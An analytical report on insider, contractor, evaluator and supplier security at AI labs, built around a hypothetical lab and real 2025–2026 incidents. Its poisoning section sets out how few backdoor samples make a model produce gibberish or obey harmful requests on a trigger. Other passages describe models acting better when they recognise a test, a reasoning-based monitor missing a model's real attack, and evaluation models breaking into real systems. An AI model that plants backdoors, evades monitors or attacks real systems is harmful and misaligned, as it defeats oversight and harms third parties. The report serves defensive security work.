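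Two resignations in 2026 show the difference between public dissent and leaking secrets. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Both men embarrassed their former employers, but neither account suggests that they gave away weights, code or research methods. Their statements are public dissent, which a security team should not investigate.

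Some warnings from staff require confidential evidence. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids developers to use contracts to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

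The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may have to rely on more general laws against retaliation. It does not give anyone a right to send secrets to a newspaper. A separate federal law of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

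Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their ISL2 measures against insider threats. Employees who can report danger safely and effectively have less reason to leak documents, and those who see a colleague stealing can use the same channel. Some of the stricter measures could weaken that protection. At ISL4, they would have the lab review what staff publish and set rules for social media, which could easily become a way to suppress criticism. The hidden marks that trace a leaked document to a spy would also trace it to a whistleblower.

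### Privacy at work

Monitoring can also discourage people who never intend to leak anything. A researcher who thinks managers read every message may stop discussing doubts about a model with colleagues, and the lab loses an early warning. NCC Group cautions that excessive security can create mistrust and backfire.

Legal limits on monitoring staff vary by place. American employers have wide freedom to monitor their own systems, though New York requires written notice and California gives employees rights over the personal data that large companies collect. European rules are stricter. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his personal messages on a work account, partly because nobody had told him in advance how far the monitoring went. A lab with offices in San Francisco and London may therefore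 need different monitoring settings for each.

NPSA asks for monitoring that is transparent, legal, ethical and proportionate. At Alder, this could mean telling staff which systems it records and how long it keeps the records, while keeping the exact alert thresholds secret. Alder could closely monitor access to the most sensitive files without monitoring private accounts, conversations with lawyers or the anonymous reporting channel.

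### Where a fair line could run

Motive is a poor way to tell whistleblowers from thieves, because a thief can claim to be worried about safety and a whistleblower may also be angry about a lost promotion. It is easier to judge what someone disclosed, to whom, and whether the recipient needed it to understand the danger.

| What the employee does | How a lab could treat it |
|---|---|
| Says publicly that the lab is reckless, without revealing secrets | As free speech, with no security case |
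| Gives a regulator the records of a skipped safety test | As a protected report; investigate the test, not the employee |
| Gives a regulator those records and unrelated training code | Protect the report, and ask the regulator to secure or return the code |
| Gives a journalist the test results, after the lab ignored an internal report | As a hard case for someone outside management; the law may not protect it |
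| Gives a rival a training method | As a breach, whatever reason the employee gives |

People will disagree most about employees who disclose secrets to journalists. A lab could reasonably say that no company can let each employee decide which secrets to publish. An employee could answer that regulators are slow and that the public bears the risk. A lab that answers internal reports quickly and lets staff go directly to its board or a regulator will face this dispute less often, and will have a better case when it does.

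The lab's managers should not decide such cases, because the complaint may be about them. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired in October 2026 is hard for outsiders to judge, partly because they have only the two sides' accounts. A lab could give these decisions to an independent board member, with an outside lawyer. It could also require the board member's approval before anyone searches the logs of an employee who has made a safety report, and keep a record of every such search where the security team cannot delete the record.

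## Contractors who train models and outsiders who test them

Because Alder employs Daniel, it could question him, offer him help or show him out of the building. It has much less contact with the 2,000 contractors who write and rate its training examples, or with the 12 evaluators who test its unreleased model. Other organisations hire these people, pay them and often decide who gets an account.

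### Who does the work, and what they can see

Besides data labellers, labs now pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write problems that models still get wrong. Staffing firms such as Mercor and Scale AI recruit many of these people and divide the work among them.

| Who | What they typically see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Prompts, the model's answers and the rating instructions | Ratings and short examples in their own batch |
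| Hired expert | The same, plus the subjects in which the lab wants to improve | Long worked answers, and marking schemes that score the model |
| Staffing firm | Workers' identities, and often every instruction and example for a project | Who gets the work, and any example before delivery |
| Evaluator | Answers from unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Usually nothing in the model, though the results may affect its release |

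An expert who writes a marking scheme may have more influence than one who writes an answer, because training software can use the scheme to score thousands of the model's attempts. Even a labeller who changes nothing can learn something useful to a rival, because a project's instructions show what the lab thinks its model does badly and what it counts as a good answer. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept instructions for Meta, Google and xAI projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open.

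Martin and Mercer's description of poorly paid gig workers fits only part of this workforce. Time reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling harmful text for OpenAI, which paid their employer $12.50 an hour. Mercor said in 2025 that it paid its experts more than $85 an hour on average. A $1,000 bribe is about three months' full-time pay at $2 an hour, but about 12 hours' pay at $85. Low pay therefore makes bribery cheaper, but low-paid workers are not necessarily more willing to take a bribe.

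Subcontracting puts more organisations between the lab and the worker. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a firm whose staff rate Google's AI answers, paid some raters $28 to $32 an hour, while people who came through other contractors got $18 to $22 for the same work. If a worker hired through several contractors lends an account to a relative, nobody at the lab will have met either person.

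These jobs are also precarious. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 of the people who trained Grok. Someone who expects to lose their job soon has little to fear from being caught, and every departure leaves an account to close.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave 11 outside launch partners and about 40 other organisations access so they could fix their own software first. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg reported two weeks later that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since launch day. The group's members belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they collected information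 about unreleased models.

Most public information about the group's method comes from Bloomberg, which relied on a person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named the addresses of other models, with help from details that hackers had taken from Mercor. The members avoided hacking tasks, reportedly so that they wouldn't be detected. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes their uses as harmless.

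News outlets' accounts of Bloomberg's report differ slightly. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the guess to the Mercor data, as SiliconANGLE does. The Next Web doesn't mention Mercor and attributes the guess to familiarity with Anthropic's naming habits. It is also more cautious about the contractor, saying they appear to have helped "at least in part". *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, dates the model's release to 14 April, a week later than The Next Web does.

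| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Someone reported access through a vendor's environment, and Anthropic investigated | Anthropic |
| There was no sign that the access reached Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic |
| Anthropic has revoked the access | Cal-CSIC, citing Anthropic |
| Three people got in | Cal-CSIC, citing public reporting |
| Use began on launch day, with a contractor's credentials and a guessed address | Bloomberg |
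| Data from the Mercor breach helped | Bloomberg, as SiliconANGLE and Quiroz-Gutierrez retell it |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source |

This may be the incident that Anthropic later disclosed, in which contractors used a flaw to obtain an API key. Anthropic learned of that incident in April, and the contractors had access for two weeks, which matches the time between the launch and Bloomberg's report. But obtaining a key through a flaw is different from guessing an address, so these could be separate incidents.

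The server needs to check whether each person is allowed to use the model they request, so that guessing a model's address isn't enough to gain access. This check would have stopped the group on the first day if the contractor's job did not include Mythos. If it did, the lab would have needed to notice that several people were sharing one login.

David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His view is supported by the 2% chance per firm assumed earlier for Alder's suppliers, at which the chance of at least one leak among 50 organisations would be 64%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was that a chat group had done so.

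### The breach at Mercor

Mercor works for several competing labs, so a thief who breaks into it may learn about all of them. Attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free program that lets software send requests to many AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Somebody had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, and Mercor said in March 2026 that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

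An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and Mercor did not confirm the whole list. If the claim is right, the workers may have the most lasting problem, because they can't change their faces as easily as a lab can change a password or a project's codename. A passport scan together with a recorded interview is also very useful to an impostor applying for remote work.

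Tom's Hardware reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor and that people whose data was at risk filed class actions. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not stop its current projects. Anthropic does not appear to have published what the breach revealed about its own work.

Pausing a contract stops the firm from receiving more secrets but does not protect the ones it has already lost. It can also leave contractors without work through no fault of their own. The lab should list what the firm knew and change whatever it can, such as keys, addresses and the questions it uses to test models. If Bloomberg's account is correct, the Mythos group exploited Mercor's data within weeks of the breach, so the lab has to do this quickly.

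### Poisoning a model through its training data

Contractors can also harm a lab by corrupting the data used to train its models. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison the models tested.

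The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, varying the number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500), the amount of clean data and the random starting conditions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random words and fragments. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. Together, the 250 came to about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion, so:

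poisoned share = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up about 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model. An attacker needed no more documents for the largest model than for the smallest, but would have needed around 5,400 if the attack had required a fixed share of the training data.

This result matters most for text from the public web, which hired raters don't write. An attacker can publish 250 pages there and hope that a lab collects them. The attack was also simple, since gibberish is much easier to produce and notice than subtly insecure code. The study did not test models as large as today's best.

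A second set of experiments in the same study is closer to contractors' work. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on examples that taught them to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples. An expert who writes five examples a day could produce 90 in 18 working days. Further training on 50 to 100 examples that showed the model how to ignore the trigger made the attack much weaker, and 2,000 such examples almost removed it. A lab that did not know the trigger would find those examples harder to write.

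People who only rate answers seem to have much less power. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons between answers for a backdoor to survive the whole training process. Suppose Alder collects 100,000 comparisons and its 2,000 contractors each supply 50. At that rate, an attacker would need 5,000 poisoned comparisons, or 100 contractors working together.

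Alder can make this harder by giving each comparison to three randomly chosen people and taking the majority view. If 5% of raters are working for an attacker, the chance that at least two of the three are is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The attacker's share of the results falls from 5% to 0.7%, but labour costs triple. This works only if the votes reach Alder unchanged. A supervisor at the staffing firm who can edit the results before delivery does not need to recruit any raters. Alder should collect each worker's answers directly, or keep a fingerprint of each answer made when the worker submits it.

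Written examples and marking schemes need a different check, because three experts given the same task would each write something different. Alder can limit how much of the material on any topic comes from one person, have someone from another firm review a sample, and look for unusual phrases that recur in one author's work.

Carelessness probably spoils much more data than sabotage does. In 2023 researchers in Switzerland gave 44 online workers a summarising task and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model to do it. The sample was small and the task suits a chatbot, but workers whose pay depends on finishing quickly face the same temptation. A lab may therefore pay for human judgement and get the output of another company's model. The sampling that catches these shortcuts may also catch some deliberate poisoning.

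### Why evaluators need so much access

Evaluators can look more dangerous than raters because they may see a lab's best model months before the public does, with its safeguards off. But a lab that kept them out would be asking everyone to trust its judgement of its own product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders cannot verify a lab's safety and security claims from public information alone. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to attack their networks.

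Some tests also fail without deep access. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, explains that reading the model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to detect this. Evaluators therefore need to see that reasoning, but labs often hide it from customers, partly because rivals could train their own models on it.

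*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how much access outside testers can get. For three weeks from 21 July 2026, OpenAI let an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They could read OpenAI's codebase, its internal documents and the monitors' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The same material would be extremely useful to someone who wanted to misuse an agent without being noticed, but the two outsiders could hardly have judged whether the monitoring worked without it.

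Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to give evaluators deep access while limiting exposure. A lab can show its most sensitive documents to only part of the evaluation team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI model summarise documents that no outsider may read. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it calls embedded assessments. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

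Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. This disagreement is hard to avoid because security can be a sound reason to refuse access or an excuse for doing so.

Counting the people who already have access can help show whether security is a good reason to withhold something from evaluators. If each person has a 0.1% yearly chance of being compromised, adding four evaluators to 1,000 employees who can read a document raises the chance of at least one compromise from 63.2% to 63.4%. If only 20 employees can read it, adding four evaluators raises the chance from 2.0% to 2.4%, an increase of about a fifth. A lab therefore needs a better reason than security to refuse to show evaluators what most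 of its staff can open. It has a stronger case for withholding a secret that very few people know, though it could still show that secret to one evaluator.

### Evaluators as targets

Attackers may target an evaluator because it has access to several labs' models and a smaller security team than any of those labs. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename, even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions from people trying to get information out of them. METR also warns them that saying it does not have access to something can reveal what it does have access to.

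A month later, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys. According to METR (2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login. The attacker asked an agent for its key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of access to public models over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner because its legitimate tests also involve enormous usage and produce many strange errors. It was not paying for the access, so it received no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

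In May, after a tip-off, METR found that attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing its systems and trying to trick its staff. During the same period, it had accidentally exposed a database containing some answers from non-public models. METR believes nobody took them. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones, and set up alerts for unusual use of keys.

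METR deserves credit for publishing these details, which few companies would have done. Its careful policy for secret models did not extend to a personal server. A lab that gives an evaluator access should also ask how the evaluator protects its least sensitive accounts, because an attacker may start there.

### Tests that escaped onto the internet

Evaluators can also cause harm without any attacker. They measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

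Irregular, a company that tests models for several labs, had built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on without either company knowing. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company and got into a database. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic, Irregular had built all four tests.

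Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the company unintentionally left internet access on and did not notice that the name it chose belonged to a real website. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic's July account describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents. Irregular also says the problem affected several customers. OpenAI has described one of its models exploiting a real website in the same way, and CyberScoop reports that the tests included unreleased models from both labs.

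Irregular made the immediate mistake, but the labs share responsibility. They supplied models without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic accepts that it could have checked the connection before the tests and monitored the records during them. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and a lab that wants results that quickly leaves it little time to check whether a simulated network is sealed.

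Reading the records afterward is a poor substitute for a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic. At ten minutes each, 141,006 runs would take one person working full time over 13 years to read. Software can do the reading, but Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the most serious case, in which a model uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated. A firewall blocks the traffic regardless of what the model writes.

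Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should run each test in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, keep the access keys outside it, and verify the settings before every test. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look outside the test environment. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is none. A monitor should end the run if the model leaves the permitted area. Some realistic tests need the internet, and for those Anthropic and the evaluator have to agree on whether they can reliably stop a run in time.

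### Working rules for both groups

A lab can control contractors' and evaluators' accounts in much the same way. Every account should belong to one named person, even if that person works for a subcontractor, and should give access only to the models that person's task requires. The lab should issue the accounts itself, because if the staffing firm issues them, the lab cannot tell whether ten people are sharing one login.

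Accounts should expire unless somebody renews them. Suppose 200 of Alder's 2,000 contractors leave each month, and their firms take 15 days on average to report it. About 100 former contractors would then be able to log in at any time. If accounts last a week and a supervisor has to confirm each renewal, the average delay falls to three and a half days, and the number who can still log in falls to about 23. Evaluators' accounts can expire on the last day of the test.

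Contractors who only write and rate answers can work through a web page on the lab's servers, with no API key to copy. Before each test of a model's hacking ability, the evaluator should try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, and should not start the test if the page loads.

The lab also needs logs that it can read without asking the other firm. For evaluators, these should show who used which model, when and how much. The two sides should also agree in advance how much use to expect. METR's stolen key was used for nearly $29,000 worth of access a day, which would have stood out against a forecast. But the lab should not routinely read the test questions, because it could then train the model to pass, deliberately or by accident. The evaluator could keep the full transcripts and share them with the lab only when there is a security incident.

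A lab has to be able to revoke access at night and on weekends, so each firm should name someone who can answer at any hour. The lab should also rehearse cutting off a whole firm and every key it holds. Contractors who report a flaw or admit a mistake need the same protection as staff, including pay while the lab investigates. Otherwise, the next person who finds a way into a secret model may tell a chat group instead of the lab.

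Being able to revoke access quickly also gives a lab power over its evaluators, since it could cut one off shortly before an embarrassing result. The contract can allow the lab to suspend access immediately for a security reason but require it to give that reason in writing within a day or two. The contract can also let someone outside the team that built the model decide whether to restore access.

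## Suppliers of software, cloud computing and business services

Suppliers of software and computing seldom send anyone into a lab's building, but their products can read the lab's messages, run inside its programs and hold its weights in memory. They can also be hard to cut off. A lab that can revoke a contractor's account in seconds may need days to stop using its chat service, because almost everyone there depends on it. What an attacker gains by breaking into a supplier depends on what that supplier does for the lab.

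| What the supplier does | Examples | How a compromise reaches the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the lab's data | Chat, sales, personnel and analytics services | The thief reads the supplier's copy, or uses its connection to read the lab's other systems |
| Writes code that runs inside the lab | Open-source packages, build tools | The lab installs the attacker's code itself, with the permissions of whoever installs it |
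| Runs or makes the lab's machines | Cloud and data-centre operators, chip and server makers | Whoever controls a machine may be able to read its memory or change what it does |

Some companies belong in more than one row. Microsoft, for example, stores customers' email, writes build tools and runs data centres.

Connections between services are easy to overlook. When an employee links a sales tool to the company's chat, the chat service gives the tool an access token, a secret code that works in place of a password. The token may work for months without anyone logging in again. In August 2025 thieves stole such tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy customer records that hundreds of companies kept in Salesforce.

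### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Its founders, who had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, were testing under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named those suppliers.

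Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours cover only the part that worked. Anthropic says the researchers had already spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If so, Cathedral turned to an easier route when the direct one failed, as one would expect from the argument for wider security.

Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, details of job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which retells a Washington Post report, adds that these systems held contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach its source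 code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral's draft describes a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the national security consequences. Both have an interest in the answer. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with three federal agencies. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although connected applications are difficult for every company to manage.

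Anthropic also said Cathedral had not fully followed the programme's terms or disclosed everything it did inside the company's systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice. Outsiders would need the logs to settle the disagreement.

Anthropic's response seems to have been quick. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," a spokesperson said in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The company cut off the access the same day, told federal officials, and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. But the monitoring may have missed the rest of Cathedral's activity, and even a same-day response can be too slow to stop a thief from copying a salary file.

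Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had criticised the company for relying on ordinary commercial software, including Slack. Keeping the most sensitive discussions out of the general chat service is cheaper and probably safer than writing a replacement. A lab that wrote its own chat program would have to find and fix every flaw itself, without the problem reports Slack gets from thousands of customers.

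### What the records could give a recruiter of spies

The records Cathedral listed would be useful to a foreign intelligence officer looking for someone to recruit, but none of them would let anyone run a model.

Salary data shows who earns less than colleagues in the same job, and how large a bribe would need to be to matter. Job offers identify people who are about to join and have not yet learned to recognise an approach, as well as candidates who may be unhappy at a rival lab. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 targeted such a job seeker. Internal messages show who knows about a project, who has complained about it, and which nicknames and abbreviations would make an impostor sound like a colleague.

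Suppose 60 of Alder's 1,000 employees know a valuable training method. A recruiter who chose employees at random would need about 17 approaches, on average, to reach one of them. If each target had a 39% chance of reporting the approach, the rate in MITRE's email experiment, the chance that none of the 17 would report it would be 0.61^17, or about 1 in 4,500. A recruiter who had read the lab's messages could go straight to the right person and would have a 61% chance of not being reported. The real advantage is smaller, because published papers and professional profiles already help recruiters narrow the list, though they rarely show who feels underpaid.

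After a breach like this, a lab should warn the people whose records were exposed and tell them what a recruiter might now know about them, because changing passwords doesn't protect details that someone has already read, such as a salary.

### Customers' names at Mixpanel

A supplier can also lose data about a lab's customers. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to see how developers used its API website. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that attackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a deceptive text message in November 2025, and that Mixpanel discovered the breach on 8 November. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* reports that Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had exported customer data. OpenAI received a copy of that data on 25 November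 and announced the breach the next day.

The data exposed in the Mixpanel incident included names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said that its own systems had not been breached, and that the attacker had not obtained chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. In *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), OpenAI first described those affected as API users. In December it updated the notice to include a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI said it had already notified these users along with everyone else affected.

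*OpenAI Breach Alert* (Constantinescu, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing, messages that trick people into giving away credentials. A thief who knows that someone uses the API can send a believable warning that their key is about to expire. OpenAI did not receive the list of possible targets, which the attacker already had, until 16 days after Mixpanel learned of the export.

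OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all suppliers. A simpler protection would have been to send Mixpanel less customer data. A company can count clicks by giving each customer a random number and keeping the list that matches numbers to names on its own servers. Anyone who stole the analytics company's data would then get a record of clicks without the customers' names.

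### Code from strangers

A typical program contains hundreds of packages, which are pieces of code that other people wrote and often give away. Each package may install others, so an engineer who installs one can end up with 50 without knowing who wrote any of them. An attacker can exploit a mistake in a package or add harmful code to it.

Three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron used an honest mistake in July 2026. Their account, by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, starts at OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on a program called Discourse on that supplier's servers:

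1. Discourse passed certain uploaded pictures to libheif, a free library that decodes images. A specially made picture exploited a flaw in libheif and gave the researchers control of the forum.
2. A separate flaw in OpenAI's own sign-in system let them move from the forum to employees' ChatGPT accounts.
3. At least one of these accounts had a connection between Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company's private code.
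4. The researchers used the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to that code, as proof, and stopped.

The attack took less than 72 hours. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that sources told the Wall Street Journal the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The researchers say they avoided reading anything sensitive. They had help from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5, which came out during the attack, quickly got past a memory protection that had blocked their earlier attempt.

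OpenAI fixed the sign-in flaw about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500. It said that its reward programme had explicitly excluded the forum and that the payment covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side. Such limits are common because a lab can't give outsiders permission to attack another company's servers. Well-meaning researchers may therefore test the connections between a lab and its suppliers less than the lab's own systems, although criminals can attack those connections without permission. A lab can ask its suppliers for contracts that allow such tests.

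KIberblick's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026) checked Hacktron's account against the published security notices. The libheif flaw had been public since 19 May, 67 days before the attack, and a newer version fixed it. But Discourse's software was built on Debian, a free operating system, which was still distributing older versions of libheif. Someone who checked only whether Discourse itself was up to date would have missed the problem.

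With malicious packages, by contrast, the newest version is the dangerous one. The LiteLLM code that let attackers into Mercor was one example. In March 2026 attackers also took over Axios, a widely used package for sending web requests (unrelated to the news outlet). OpenAI said in April that an automated process for signing its Mac applications had downloaded and run the malicious version. The process had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. The company found no evidence that anyone had taken the certificate or user data, but it replaced the certificate as a precaution. It traced the problem to a setting that accepted the newest version of the package immediately, without requiring a specific version or a waiting period.

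Such code can spread quickly. During one of the cybersecurity tests that went wrong, an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python code. The security company Sophos reports that 15 real systems downloaded the package in the hour or so it was available. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to examine them. The code ran on installation, stole credentials and used them to move through that company's network. An AI lab's build system installs packages in much the same way.

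### Pinning versions without missing repairs

Pinning means recording the exact version and fingerprint of every package a program uses, so that the build system rejects anything else. The lab keeps its own copies of approved packages and builds from those. When a new version appears, software compares it with the old one and checks for warning signs, such as code that runs on installation or contacts an unfamiliar address. For programs that handle weights or training data, an engineer also reads the changes.

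A lab could also wait a week before it accepts a new version. The malicious package on PyPI would have been gone long before then, but the same wait would have delayed the repair to libheif. Alder could apply the wait to ordinary updates and install urgent security fixes within a day, after a quick review, starting with programs that open files from strangers. Someone has to track which fixes are urgent, but the libheif developers had changed the faulty code the previous year without labelling the change as a security fix.

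Neither waiting to install new versions of software nor reading their code is reliable against a patient attacker. In 2024 an engineer at Microsoft noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool. The attacker had spent more than two years helping with the project and earning the maintainers' trust. The compromised version had been available for about five weeks when the engineer found the backdoor.

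A lab therefore also has to limit what a package can reach once it runs. A build server can work without general internet access or permanent keys, and malicious code running on it then has little to steal and no easy way to send it out. After Hacktron's report, Discourse began processing images in a sandbox, an isolated space where a malicious image can do much less damage.

### The operator of the machines

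Even a lab that checks all its code usually runs it on another company's computers. Encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but processors have traditionally needed unencrypted data to work on. A cloud operator's administrators control the software that the lab's programs run on, so they may be able to copy the weights from memory. The operator's technicians can also physically open the machines.

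An attacker can also abuse the operator's position. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to email accounts at about 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The State Department was able to report the intrusion because it had paid for detailed logs that many other customers did not have. A lab's own access controls cannot stop an attacker who can forge logins in this way.

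Confidential computing removes some of this power. RAND recommended it for protecting weights in 2024, and it works roughly like this:

1. The lab stores the weights with the cloud operator in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere.
2. The operator's server starts a protected area, and the processor encrypts that area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip.
3. The chip signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. Engineers call this attestation.
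4. The lab's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it sends the key for the weights to the protected area.

An administrator who copies the memory now gets encrypted data. If the administrator changes the software to leak the weights, the software's fingerprint changes and the key server does not send the key.

The lab still has to trust the chip's maker and design. In October 2025 academic researchers described a device, built for under $1,000, that sat between a processor and its memory and let them extract keys used to sign such statements. They needed physical access to the server, which a cloud operator's technicians have. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a remote administrator, or a hacker using that administrator's account, than against an operator determined to cheat.

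It also doesn't remove the risk from the lab's own staff. An engineer who can add a fingerprint to the approved list can approve software that leaks the weights, so that change needs two-person control. Training is harder to protect than answering users' questions, because data moves constantly among thousands of processors and every link between them needs protection. The operator can also switch the machines off at any time.

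Hardware makers, further up the supply chain, could deliberately build a flaw into a chip that defeats the protections in all the software running on it, and a lab has few ways to inspect chips for such flaws. It can buy through channels where nobody knows which machine will go to which customer, check the signatures on the software built into each device, and watch for unexpected network traffic. These measures make targeted tampering harder but do little about a flaw in every chip of a particular model.

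### Ranking suppliers by the harm they could do

Since a lab cannot inspect every supplier this closely, it has to choose. Spending is a poor guide. Here are some of Alder's suppliers, in order of the harm an attacker could do through them:

| Supplier | Yearly cost | What an attacker could do through it | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | $400 million | Read weights in memory or stop all work | Highest |
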